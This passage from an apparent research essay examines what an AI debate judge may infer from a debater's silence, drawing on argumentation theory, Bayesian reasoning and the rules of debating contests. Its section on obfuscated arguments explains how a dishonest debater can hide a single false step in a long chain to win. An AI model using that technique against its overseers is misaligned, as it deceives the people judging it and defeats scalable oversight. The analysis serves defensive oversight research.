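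A third possibility is that B is honest but can't find the flaw that matters. The game-tree argument depends on B always finding the best reply. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this assumption fails. With little computation, a dishonest debater can construct what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which the honest debater could refute only by solving an intractable problem. An honest B who suspects that A's main argument is wrong, but can't say where, may turn to a smaller error that is easy to demonstrate.

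The reward can also push debaters toward side issues. Irving and colleagues note that when only winning counts, a player who is behind will gamble, since losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. They expect these gambles to sometimes produce subtle arguments that turn out to matter, and sometimes misleading ones. If B knows that the server logs support A, B's best gamble may be to attack the engineer and hope the judge forgets the rollback.

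### Dung's theory of attack and defense

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed a theory that shows which arguments survive an exchange. It represents a case only as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, leaving out what the arguments are about. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks each of that argument's attackers.

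The most cautious way to decide which arguments to accept is to start with those that nothing attacks, then keep adding arguments that the accepted ones defend until there are none left to add. Dung calls the result the grounded extension. Dung's more permissive standards also accept every unattacked argument, because any set that meets them includes the whole grounded extension.

Dung illustrates the principle in the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first speaker says that negotiation is impossible because the second speaker's government doesn't recognize his. She replies that his government doesn't recognize hers either. These two arguments attack each other. He then says that hers is a terrorist government, which attacks her reply by justifying the refusal to recognize it. Nothing attacks this last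 remark, so it is accepted, and it defends his original argument.

In the outage debate, A's three reasons (the rollback, the timing and the recollection) all attack B's position that the change was not the cause. B's objection attacks only the recollection, and B's bare denial of A's answer attacks nothing because it gives no reason. Nothing attacks the rollback, the timing or B's objection, so all three are accepted under the theory. The recollection is rejected because B's objection attacks it. B's position is also rejected because the rollback and the timing attack it, so B's successful objection doesn't change the result.

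In the debate about memory, A's three linked premises form a single argument. B's log attacks that argument and nothing attacks the log, so A's argument is rejected and B's position is accepted. The theory doesn't determine which of these diagrams to draw, so the analyst must first decide whether A gave three arguments or one.

Dung's theory also has no measure of how strong each argument is. If B had refuted the rollback and the timing but forgotten the recollection, the recollection would stand unattacked, which is enough to exclude B's position. Yet on the earlier numbers it gives odds of only 1.5:1, or a probability of 60%. A judge who used the theory alone would treat B's one omission as decisive, however trivial the forgotten argument. Acceptance also depends on what the debaters said. If A had blamed the outage on the phase of the moon and B had ignored it, the judge would also have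 to accept that.

### What makes one argument stronger than another

Saying that B ignored A's stronger arguments requires some measure of strength. In *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength*, Prakken (2024) separates three kinds, following Aristotle's division between logic, dialectic and rhetoric. Logical strength is how well an argument supports its conclusion, and the likelihood ratios measure something like this. Dialectical strength is how hard the argument is to attack as a debate continues. Rhetorical strength is how well it persuades an audience, which Prakken regards as a matter for psychology.

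Prakken compares two arguments dialectically by first asking which currently has the better standing. If they are equal, he counts the ways an opponent could still successfully attack each one and prefers the argument with fewer. An argument with two disputable premises therefore tends to do worse than one with a single disputable premise, even if both are currently unchallenged. Prakken notes that many decision-makers know this and give as little justification as possible for their decisions, to reduce the chance of a successful appeal. A debater who can lose over any one flaw has the same incentive. So A would be safer leaving the engineer out, though the judge would then lose a little real evidence.

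By Prakken's measure, surviving an attack can make an argument stronger than one that nobody has attacked. Suppose B says traffic fell during the rollback, and A produces a record showing that it didn't. If the record is beyond dispute and B has no other possible objection, the rollback argument is safe. B never answered the timing argument but could still object that another team released a change in the same minute. The rollback argument would then be stronger than the timing argument, so an unanswered argument isn't necessarily the hardest to answer.

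A's original reasons can rank differently under the three kinds of strength. The rollback affects the conclusion most, with a ratio of 10, but B could question the traffic, other repairs made at the same time or how many servers recovered. The timing has a ratio of only 4 but rests on two log entries, so it may give B the fewest points to attack. A judge who can't interpret logs may find the engineer most persuasive, because this is a real person describing something that happened before.

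Whether B's reply misleads the judge about the answer depends on how much the argument it addresses affects the conclusion. But an argument's persuasiveness can still give B a good reason to address it, even if it is weak. Suppose the engineer's story impresses the judge so much that the judge gives it a ratio of 10 instead of 1.5. The odds for A would then be 400:1, which is too high, and B's objection would correct that mistake. The corrected odds would still favor A at 40:1.

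## What a judge may conclude from an opponent's silence

B never mentioned the rollback. A judge who notices this may suspect that B had no good reply, and conclude that the rollback argument is probably sound. A sound argument here is one with no flaw that would lead a fully informed judge to reject it or give it less weight. The inference rests on four premises about the opponent:

- B saw the argument.
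- B had room to answer it.
- B wanted to win.
- B could have exposed a flaw if there was one.

If all four are true, B would probably have exposed any flaw, so the missing reply suggests that there wasn't one.

### How much silence is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if sound) / P(silence if unsound)

P(silence if sound) is usually below 1, because a debater can write a bad rebuttal to a sound argument. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that the rollback argument is sound:

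| Situation | P(silence if sound) | P(silence if unsound) | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| B would expose most flaws | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |
| B has space for only a few replies | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| B is equally likely to be silent either way | equal | equal | 50% |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If B replies to nearly everything, the probabilities might be 0.16 and 0.02, and the judge would still reach 89%.

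The effect on the verdict is smaller. Suppose the judge ignores A's other two reasons, and would give A's answer odds of 10:1 if the rollback argument is sound and 1:1 if it is worthless. Before considering the silence, the judge should give A's answer about a 70% chance of being right. Silence raises this to 86% in the first case and 73% in the second.

The starting odds matter too. If A had blamed the phase of the moon, the judge might give that argument a 1% chance of being sound, and a ratio of 8 would raise it only to about 7%. Even 7% is too high, because B would probably ignore such an argument, expecting the judge to dismiss it.

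Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, work out more generally when the absence of an argument counts as evidence. In a debate, the hypothesis would be that the rollback argument is flawed, and the absent arguments would be good objections to it. The judge doesn't know how many good objections exist. Eva and Hartmann assume that the more there are, the more probable a flaw is and the more likely somebody is to find an objection. They also assume that if the judge knew the number, learning whether anyone had found one wouldn't change the probability of a flaw. Under these assumptions, hearing no good objection makes a flaw less probable.

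They acknowledge that this reasoning can apply to both sides, and that someone who considers only one side's missing arguments is ignoring relevant evidence. For example, A never answered B's objection to the engineer's recollection, but the judge learns nothing from that silence because the debate ended right after B objected. A would have been silent whether or not the objection was sound.

### Seeing the argument, having room and wanting to win

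The judge can often tell from the transcript whether B had a chance to see the argument. If debaters write simultaneously, B cannot answer an argument that first appears in the final round, so B's silence about it has a ratio of 1.

It is harder to tell whether B had enough room. A debater with 100 words may know a good reply and spend the words on something else. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in ordinary conversation. Sanford Goldberg holds that, unless listeners have reason not to, they may presume that a silent person accepts what someone has just said. *Conversational silence reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) reports that in Goldberg's 2020 version, listeners may presume only that the silent person hasn't rejected it.

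Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, argues against presuming that silence means agreement. People may stay silent because they have less power than the speaker, because they are shy, or because they are tired and thinking about something else. They may also save their objections for the issues that matter most to them, as colleagues do at a department meeting. Other people often can't tell which reason applies.

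Goldberg's presumption depends on people in a conversation cooperating and expecting each other to speak up rather than leave a false impression. Debaters are opponents, so a judge has to rely on B's wish to win as the reason B would speak up. Shyness and differences in status probably explain less of the silence in debate than in Lackey's examples, but the need to ration replies explains at least as much when the word limit is tight.

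A judge can learn from which argument B chooses to answer. On the likelihood ratios used earlier, an attack on the rollback with an 18% chance of success helped B as much as a certain success against the recollection. If B has space for one reply and expects the judge to weigh the reasons correctly, choosing the recollection suggests that B thought the chance of refuting the rollback was below 18%. A judge who treats any successful rebuttal as decisive learns less from B's choice, because B would attack the easiest target even with a good answer to the rollback.

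Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether people draw conclusions from what a persuader chooses to present. In their game, a judge decides whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one. One contestant wants the judge to say "longer" and the other wants "shorter." If the contestant who wants "longer" shows a six-inch stick, that stick is longer than five inches, but the judge can also infer that none of the others is longer than six.

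Of the 723 participants, 67% expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence available. When these people saw a weak stick, such as the six-inch one, their average belief in that contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The other participants averaged 50.1. So a judge who expects B to lead with the best available objection has some reason to think less of B's case if B's only objection is about the engineer's memory.

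This inference works only if the source is well informed, as the contestants were. Barnett and colleagues mention the related effect of faint praise. "James has very good handwriting" is damning from someone who would know about James's other abilities, but not from someone who has seen only his handwriting.

People sometimes infer too little from an omission. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

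Researchers try to get AI debaters to compete by instructing them to win. Carro and colleagues told theirs that winning was the primary objective, asked them to point out flaws in the opponent's arguments, and did not allow them to concede. A debater facing a sound argument under these instructions can write a bad rebuttal or say nothing, so some silences probably replace concessions. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) also warns debaters in its prompt that dropped arguments count as conceded, which is a rule in some contests. Such a warning gives a debater more reason to answer flawed arguments, but also to invent replies to sound ones.

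Models may not fully follow such instructions. One of Michael and colleagues' tips for judges is to ask for a summary of the whole story, because an AI debater assigned the wrong answer may reveal the right one as a result of its training. If a model is reluctant to argue against what it believes, its silence about a sound argument is quite informative. But if it makes little effort whether or not the argument is sound, it will also miss flaws, so a judge can conclude much less from its silence.

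### Obfuscated arguments

The premise that B could have exposed a flaw is the hardest to check, because the judge doesn't know what B knows. It is also the one that failed when OpenAI tested debate with people in both roles. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in debates about physics questions too hard for the judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

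Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors, other than itself if it were prime. The dishonest debater says no and picks a number X somewhere in the range where a factor might be. The argument has two steps:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

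The honest debater knows that at least one step is false, but not which. Anyone who could always tell could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and factoring a number this large is extremely hard. Bob narrowed the range the same way in the debate about the number of primes up to 100, but he could count the primes in each half.

The honest debater does have a good argument that the number is not prime, since a standard test shows this and a proof shows that the test is reliable. The proof also has two steps, first that a lemma is true and then that it implies the test is always correct. But the dishonest debater can give the same response, that one of these steps must be wrong and it is hard to say which. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, those in the honest one will all be correct, and those in the dishonest one almost always will be too.

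Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. The judge could then reason that an opponent would have found a mistake in the proof, but could easily have missed a factor. P(silence if unsound) is low for the proof and close to 1 for the dishonest argument. The problem is serious when the honest debater has no such explanation, or can't convey it to the judge.

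They also give a general recipe for these arguments. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is related to the question, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the debater's answer, then repeats the procedure.

A version in formal logic shows why the error is hard to find. Suppose that F is false, and the dishonest debater wants to prove it. The debater picks a statement P that has an even chance of being true, and makes two claims:

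1. P is true.
2. If P is true, then F is true.

Suppose a debater defends a false claim F with two claims, P and "if P, then F". Together they imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If P is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If P is false, the second claim counts as true in formal logic because its condition is never met. The debater can then defend each claim with two more of the same kind, which gives four claims. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

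If the honest debater can only guess where the error is, one guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, so P(silence if unsound) is above 0.999. The honest debater would also have nothing to say against a sound argument, so silence is almost no evidence about whether the argument is sound. If the judge still assumes the earlier ratio of 8, silence will raise the judge's confidence in an unsound argument from 50% to 89%. An honest debater who says only "there is a mistake somewhere" also leaves every step unanswered, because that objection gives no reason to reject any particular step.

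The judge can't fix this by ignoring silence altogether. Honest arguments can also be long, with many steps that all have to be right, and a dishonest opponent can claim that one step contains a hidden error. A judge who gives no credit to a long argument that has survived scrutiny will reject many good ones. Barnes and Christiano show partial trees for two honest arguments about physics. Each tree already had about 30 questions and answers, though they had expanded less than half of it. To side with the honest debater on a question at the end of a branch, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident.

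An honest debater who argues that the opponent's whole approach is suspicious may struggle to convince the judge, because an expert's suspicion can rest on experience that is hard to put into an argument. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, without being able to prove this to a layperson.

The evidence comes from a small number of problems. Barnes and Christiano said they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The advantage to a dishonest debater was also less clear in free-form debates, where debaters could already be ambiguous or change the subject. Later theorists took the problem seriously. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for instance, designed prover-estimator debate so that an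 honest debater can win without finding the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument if a random search would probably find a flaw. This is the case if the argument is short, or if it can be false only when many of its parts are. The example of the 99 papers from Li and colleagues shows the difference. A debater claims that most of the papers support a statistical assumption, and the opponent checks eight of the supposedly supporting ones at random and finds nothing wrong:

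| Claimed support | Fewest bad papers if the claim of a majority is false | Chance that eight checks find none of them | Probability of a majority, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 8% | 93% |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 84% | 54% |

The last column assumes that the opponent always tells good papers from bad ones. The same eight checks provide strong evidence for the claim of 66 and hardly any for the claim of 50. To interpret the opponent's silence, the judge therefore needs to know how many errors would overturn the conclusion.

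False claims are harder to find the deeper they lie. If a random choice at each level leads to a false part with probability 1/4, following one path down three levels reaches a false claim with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can reduce this difficulty by more than a constant factor if it can only query human judgments and has no information about how people reach them.

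### Glazer and Rubinstein's model of replies

A judge can learn from which piece of true evidence a debater offers in reply to an argument, as well as from the arguments the debater leaves unanswered. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies this choice of evidence in a small mathematical model.

A question has five aspects, numbered 1 to 5, and each favors debater 1 or debater 2, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible situations. The correct verdict goes to the debater whom at least three aspects favor. Both debaters know which situation they are in, but the listener doesn't. A debater can argue only by showing that a particular aspect favors them, and can't lie about it. The listener has time for two arguments in total and chooses in advance which combinations of arguments will win.

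If only debater 1 speaks, the obvious rule is that debater 1 wins by presenting any two favorable aspects, but this gives the wrong verdict in all ten situations in which exactly two aspects favor debater 1. A better rule requires two aspects from {1, 2, 3} or both from {4, 5}. Anyone with at least three favorable aspects has two in the same group, so debater 1 never loses when the correct verdict is a win. The rule errs only in the four situations in which debater 1 has exactly two favorable aspects and both are in the same group.

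If the debaters speak simultaneously, with one argument each, the best rules produce five errors. In one such rule, the aspects form a circle and debater 2 wins by naming a neighbor of the aspect debater 1 named. In ten situations neither debater has a sure way to win, so the result is effectively a coin toss and the expected number of errors is five.

The best procedure lets debater 2 hear debater 1's argument before replying. It makes only three errors with this rule:

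| Debater 1 cites | Debater 2 wins by citing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

*More on Glazer and Rubinstein on debates* (2011), a blog post, points out that only 8 of the 20 possible pairs of argument and reply favor debater 2, who has the advantage of speaking last with full knowledge. If only aspects 1 and 2 favor debater 1, debater 1 can cite aspect 1 and win undeservedly, because debater 2 would need aspect 2 to answer it. The same happens if only aspects 3 and 4 favor debater 1. In the third error, debater 1 loses undeservedly, because aspects 1, 3 and 5 favor debater 1 but debater 2 has a winning reply to each.

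Under this rule, a reply's strength depends on the argument it answers. Suppose debater 1 cites aspect 1, and debater 2 answers with aspect 3. Debater 2 would have won by citing aspect 2, so the listener can infer that aspect 2 also favors debater 1. Debater 1 then deserves to win unless aspects 4 and 5 both favor debater 2, which makes the probability 75%. It would be 50% if the listener took the arguments literally, because each debater has shown one favorable aspect and three are unknown. If debater 2 answers with aspect 4 instead, the strategies in the model imply that aspects 2 and 3 both favor debater 1, who then certainly deserves to win.

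The order also matters. Debater 2's reply fails if debater 1 cites argument 1 and debater 2 answers with argument 3, or if debater 1 cites argument 3 and debater 2 answers with argument 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal procedure in their model has at least one pair of arguments in which neither is a good answer to the other.

They suggest that people interpret ordinary debates in a similar way. In their example, two speakers debate whether education has improved in most of the world's capitals. One shows that it has deteriorated in Bangkok. The other has equally good evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to mention only one. Half of 38 students at Tel Aviv University thought Manila was the most persuasive answer, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of a group of 62 chose Brussels.

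Because students might expect education in neighboring countries to rise and fall together, Glazer and Rubinstein also asked about two television channels, using expert reports on which channel had better programs each weekday. To answer a report about Tuesday, 69% of 58 students preferred to cite the report about Wednesday rather than the one about Thursday, though both were equally favorable.

They interpret answering Bangkok with Brussels as an admission that Manila supports the other side. A debate judge could apply the same reasoning to a reply that avoids the closest counterexample. Suppose A says the Stockholm servers failed soon after receiving a software change, and B answers that the Singapore servers received it and kept working. If the Oslo servers have the same hardware and traffic as the Stockholm ones, and B also has their records, the judge may reasonably suspect that the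 Oslo servers failed too. The choice of Singapore means much less if B doesn't have those records.

But a simple version of this rule can be quite inaccurate. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a listener who requires debaters to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This rule makes seven errors, six of them against the first speaker, compared with four for the best rule in which only one debater speaks. For example, the first speaker loses even when three cities, Bangkok, Cairo and Brussels, are favorable, because the opponent can answer Bangkok with Manila and either of the others with Mexico City.

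The model is also much simpler than an AI debate. All its arguments are true and equally strong, while an AI debater can lie and A's reasons differed in strength. A counterargument in the model is new evidence for the other side, which doesn't by itself count as a reply under the definition used here. Both debaters know every fact and how the listener will interpret their choices. Glazer and Rubinstein say they aren't offering a general theory of debate.

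They also show that the number of errors depends on the moves they allow. If debater 1 has to list three favorable aspects, and debater 2 wins by showing that one of them is unfavorable to debater 1, there are no errors. Silence from debater 2 then proves that debater 1 is right, because debater 2 knows all five aspects. But if exactly one of the three is false and debater 2 can only guess which, debater 1 still wins two times out of three.

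## When a debater owes an answer: argumentation theory, debating contests and courts

B's silence about the rollback may help the judge decide whether the argument is sound, but whether B owed A an answer is a separate question. Some debating contests punish silence heavily, courts often overlook it, and philosophers disagree about how much anyone has to answer.

### Duties to answer in argumentation theory

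In *Manifest Rationality* (2000), the philosopher Ralph Johnson held that someone who wants to persuade people rationally must give reasons for the conclusion and also address the objections and rival positions those people are likely to know about. He called this second part of an argument the dialectical tier. By his standard, A's case is incomplete until A addresses the obvious objection that traffic might have fallen during the rollback, even if B never raises it.

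The usual complaint about Johnson's requirement is that nobody can answer every objection. Trudy Govier, another philosopher, pointed out that an answer to an objection is also an argument, so it would need its own dialectical tier. If every argument faces three objections and every answer faces three more, there are 120 objections to deal with after four levels. The requirement therefore needs some limit on which objections count. In a debate, replies already have a limit, because B has to consider only what A argued. But Johnson's duty also covers weaknesses that the opponent hasn't noticed, so an AI debater that knew of a serious flaw in its own case would have to bring it up, even at the risk of losing.

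Pragma-dialectics, a theory developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, states the duty to answer as rules for discussions meant to resolve a disagreement. Anyone who advances a standpoint must defend it when asked. If the defense fails, they must withdraw the standpoint, and if it succeeds conclusively, the other party must withdraw their doubts. Someone who only doubts a claim doesn't have to prove the opposite. But in AI debate, B also defends an answer, so B has to both support that answer and challenge A's.

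These rules suit people who are willing to change their minds. Kock (2017), in *Deliberative Rhetoric*, objects that political debaters are trying to win and can't be expected to agree at the end. The same is largely true of AI debaters, especially when researchers forbid them to concede, as Carro and colleagues did. B will never concede that A has successfully defended the rollback, so the judge has to decide when a point is settled.

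Kock, who studies rhetoric at the University of Copenhagen, argues that debaters have a different duty, which is to admit that the other side has good arguments and explain why they find their own stronger. This helps citizens most, because political debate is mainly about what to do, and each citizen has to weigh a proposal's advantages and disadvantages personally. In a war to remove a tyrant, for example, the tyrant's removal is a real advantage and the loss of life is a real disadvantage. Neither makes the other untrue, and no common unit exists for measuring them. Trying to rebut the other side's good arguments is often a mistake, because there may be nothing wrong with them. Kock thinks that debaters who believe they must defeat every opposing argument will be tempted to distort or ignore the good ones.

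Most AI debate experiments use questions with a right answer. The software change either caused the outage or didn't, and Kock accepts that in such disputes the losing side's arguments turn out to have supported the wrong answer. But until the question is settled, the judge has evidence on both sides to compare. B could admit that the rollback is evidence against B's answer, then argue that the failure of two regions that never received the change is stronger evidence for it. This would probably help the judge more than a strained objection to the rollback, and it would take about as many words.

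### The flow

Competitive debaters keep track of who has answered what by taking notes in columns, one for each speech. These notes are called the flow. Each argument goes in the column for the speech in which it first appears, and any reply goes beside it in the next column. If A had a second speech in the outage debate, the flow might look like this:

| A's first speech | B's speech | A's second speech |
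|---|---|---|
| Rollback ended the outage | | B never answered this |
| Outage began minutes after the change | | |
| Engineer recalls a similar fault | Vague memory, no date | |

The two blanks in B's column show that B dropped the arguments about the rollback and the timing. A also dropped B's objection to the engineer's recollection.

The blank at the end of the second row matters under some rules. *General Debate Judge Guide*, a set of instructions for judges at an American tournament, requires debaters to extend their arguments, that is, to restate them briefly in each later speech and deal with any replies. Judges disregard arguments that don't appear in the final speeches. A forgot to repeat the timing argument, so judges would disregard it even though B never answered it, and would count only the rollback argument.

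A blank cell shows only that the note-taker wrote nothing there. B may have answered implicitly, or the note-taker may have missed the reply while writing down something else. WUDC warns debaters that they are poor judges of their own debates, partly because they spend much of the time conferring with a partner and preparing what to say next, and can miss replies.

Under the guide's rules, a debater has to answer an argument at the first opportunity and can't drop it and return to it later. This can be demanding in American policy debate, where two teams of two argue over a question of public policy. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) gives each speaker an eight-minute constructive speech to build a case and a five-minute rebuttal. The affirmative team speaks first and last, so the negative team gives two speeches in a row in the middle of the debate,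 separated only by three minutes of questions. The next affirmative speaker then has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of argument.

### Counting a dropped argument as true

The National Speech & Debate Association's rules for policy debate set out the speeches and their lengths but attach no penalty to a dropped argument. Many American judges penalize it by custom. According to the *General Debate Judge Guide*, which covers several formats, a dropped argument is "automatically considered true," even if the judge disagrees with it. The debater who dropped it loses that argument but can still win the debate, because the other side has to show that the arguments it won matter more.

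The rule is mainly meant to be fair to the debaters. Students at these tournaments choose neither the topic nor their side, so a judge who voted on personal opinion would punish some of them for an assignment. The guide makes it the opposing team's job to point out errors. The rule is also easy to apply, because the judge only has to check whether the other team replied.

*Tech and Truth* (Engel, 2021) describes a long-running division among judges over how far to take this. A pure "tech" judge accepts any conceded claim, even an obviously false one. A pure "truth" judge votes for whichever arguments seem correct, and may ignore a concession or supply connections that the debaters never made. Engel dislikes both extremes. If tech judges accept claims without reasons, debaters can list assertions such as "Vote aff because the sky is blue" until an opponent forgets to answer one. And if each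 side fails to answer an unsupported reason to vote for the other, the judge has to accept both and can't pick a winner.

The strict rule also rewards the spread, the tactic of making more arguments than an opponent can answer. In *Argument Talk*, a magazine column for lawyers, Garner calls it a common strategy in school debating. Suppose A and B have 100 words each. A makes six claims of 15 words each, and B needs 25 words to rebut each claim. B can answer only four, so the other two count as true. A would gain nothing by explaining those two better, and would have to drop one of the six claims to make room for the explanation.

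Speed makes this worse in spoken contests, but AI debaters can use the same tactic in writing. A word limit doesn't prevent it, because the limit applies to the replies as well.

### Weighing an unanswered argument

At the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), judges give an unanswered argument the weight it had when the speaker made it. In the championships' British Parliamentary format, two teams of two argue each side in seven-minute speeches, and judges rank the four teams. According to the WUDC manual, arguments nobody has rebutted remain "as true in the context of the debate as they were when presented." This wording is from the original edition, compiled for the 2015 championships in Malaysia, and may have changed when WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 or updated it for the 2026 championships in Sofia.

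The rule protects teams that speak early. In a debate with eight speeches, later speakers may turn to other issues and never mention the first team's arguments. Judges shouldn't mark that team down because "the debate moved on." If its arguments were good and nobody answered them, it may deserve to beat the teams that ignored it.

But a weak argument doesn't become strong because nobody answers it. WUDC tells judges that an unrebutted point requiring some leaps of logic is often more persuasive than one that the other side has thoroughly rebutted. A well-reasoned argument with fewer unsupported assumptions is better than either. Judges can't disregard even a seriously implausible argument if nobody rebuts it, but it may be worth very little. If a debater in the outage debate blamed the phase of the moon and nobody rebutted it, judges would accept the claim as true under the strict American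 rule but give it almost no weight under WUDC's.

Teams also don't have to answer everything. In a debate on legalizing drugs, a team can ignore the statement that some drugs are less harmful than others. The statement is relevant, but the speaker hasn't explained why it supports legalization. WUDC calls such material "pre-argumentative" and tells judges not to complete it for the speaker.

Taken literally, the rule means an argument gains no credit when the opponent passes over it, which excludes the inference from silence discussed earlier. That makes sense in a contest where a speaker has seven minutes and up to three teams to think about. But in a debate where B had plenty of room to reply and was known to be good at finding flaws, judges who followed the rule would discard useful information.

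WUDC does let judges draw a conclusion from one kind of avoidance, refusing every point of information. Points of information are comments or questions of up to 15 seconds that opponents may offer during the middle five minutes of a speech. The speaker chooses which to accept and should take at least one. If opponents offer a reasonable number and the speaker refuses them all, judges become less confident that the speaker's arguments could survive an attack, though good rebuttal can restore some of that confidence. A speaker who refuses every point and also avoids particular arguments from the other side will probably do badly.

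Even so, judges are not allowed to imagine the refused questions and credit the other team with them. Where two teams had no chance to respond to each other, judges have to estimate how well each team's arguments would have held up. WUDC treats this as a last resort and asks judges to base the estimate on other material from the debate where possible. A judge faces the same problem in the last round of an AI debate with simultaneous speeches.

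### Judges who won't vote on a thin argument

Some American judges treat an unanswered argument as conceded but don't count every sentence as an argument. The National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, an essay by the coach Bryce Piotrowski, gives an example from public forum debate, another two-against-two format. The affirmative team says, without evidence, that large data centers use so much water that they will destroy the environment, that this will cause extinction, and that extinction outweighs everything else. The negative team never answers this claim but is ahead on every other point.

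A judge who votes negative has already decided that some dropped arguments don't count. Piotrowski then shortens the affirmative's claim step by step until it consists of little more than the words "data centers" and "extinction." He argues that every reasonable judge would stop counting it as an argument at some point, so judges disagree only about where that point is.

His own test is whether he could explain the argument back to the debaters, including the reasons for it and why it matters, without adding any reasoning of his own. If he can't, he ignores the argument until somebody completes it. If the team supplies the missing reason only near the end, he treats it as a new argument made too late. Otherwise a team could make a vague claim early, see whether its opponents answered it, and explain it only when those opponents had little time left to respond.

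Piotrowski's strongest complaint is that judges who say they never intervene often intervene without noticing. They fill gaps in an argument from their own knowledge of the topic, or from parts of a document that the speaker didn't read aloud. Debaters who spent time pointing out that the argument was incomplete are then told that they failed to respond to it. An AI judge could easily make the same mistake. Language models are good at making sense of fragments, so a model might supply the missing reasoning and credit it to the debater who left it out.

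Individual judges take similar positions in *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of statements from an American college tournament. Brandon Rivera writes that a dropped argument doesn't oblige him to vote for it. The team that made it gets a chance to explain why it is the most important argument in the debate, and may still lose if it only repeats that the argument went unanswered. Charles Kincy prefers a single well-developed argument to eight that are short and hard to follow. If a debate comes down to a factual dispute, he will research it for up to five minutes, which goes well beyond what most contest rules allow. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, the argument counts for neither side.

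Kyle Lee, a former competitor writing for Ethos Debate, learned about these judges by losing a 2019 quarterfinal. He made about eight direct responses to his opponent's case, along with his own main arguments. His opponent condensed the whole speech into three points and replied to those. Lee told the judges that his responses had gone unanswered, but he lost two to one. He later concluded that the responses were too slight to decide the debate, since each was only a label and one sentence of explanation, lasting about 15 seconds. He now advises debaters to be wary of claiming victory on a dropped argument that got less than 30 seconds in their last speech. The condensed reply may also have answered more than Lee noticed.

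Requiring a reason removes much of the incentive to make many tiny arguments. In the earlier example, A's two unanswered 15-word claims would count only if each contained a reason, and it is hard to make a claim, give a reason and say why it matters in 15 words. A would do better with three claims of 33 words, all of which B has room to answer.

Judges need some discretion to apply the requirement, and Engel considers the objection that this would let them decide debates by finding flaws in arguments they dislike. He answers that a judge should reject an argument only if a necessary reason is missing, and leave weak reasons for the opponent to attack. He would also let judges reject claims that are blatantly false. That may work in a school debate, where judges usually know enough to recognize nonsense. A judge of an AI debate may be unable to tell whether an omitted step is a real gap or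 something any expert would consider too obvious to mention, and a claim that looks blatantly false to a weak judge may be true.

### New arguments and late replies

Most contests restrict what debaters can introduce at the end. In British Parliamentary debating, the last speaker for each side, called the whip, summarizes the debate. The opposition whip speaks last of all, and WUDC forbids that speaker to add new arguments because nobody can respond to them. The government whip, who speaks just before, may add some, but judges give them limited weight. Judges ignore a forbidden new argument and apply no further penalty.

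The ban covers new reasons to support a side and new claims about what will happen or what is morally right. Whips may still offer rebuttal, new examples, and better explanations or defenses of arguments already made. A new rebuttal can be hard to distinguish from a new argument. WUDC asks judges to consider whether the material raises a new issue, or a new way of winning an old one, that the other side has little chance to address.

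Suppose B ignores the rollback until the final speech, then says that traffic happened to fall at the same moment. Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, this answer comes too late, and the point about the rollback still counts as true. In British Parliamentary debating, B could call the answer rebuttal, which is allowed, but a judge might decide that the traffic is a new issue.

World Schools debating, an international format for school teams, has an intermediate rule. Each side gives three main speeches and a short closing speech called the reply. According to WSDC's *Judge Academy*, training material adapted from the 2024 championships, a third speaker may introduce a new argument only if the team's first speaker announced it, but may respond to an argument from the other side's first speech even if both teammates passed over it. Judges credit the content of this late response but deduct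 marks for strategy, which accounts for 20% of the total. An opposition team that first makes a critical response in its third speech can in theory still win if the response is thorough. WSDC considers this a bad plan, partly because a single speech seldom leaves enough time. The proposition also has very little opportunity to respond, since the reply speeches can't include new arguments.

A judge who wants to know what caused the outage may lose a true explanation by excluding B's late point. But if the judge accepts the point at face value, B gains by holding it back until A can't check it. A might have had records showing that the traffic fell an hour later. The best solution is to give A another turn. If the rules don't allow one, the judge can record that B answered the rollback point but that the answer is untested, and rely on the answer only as far as B supported it.

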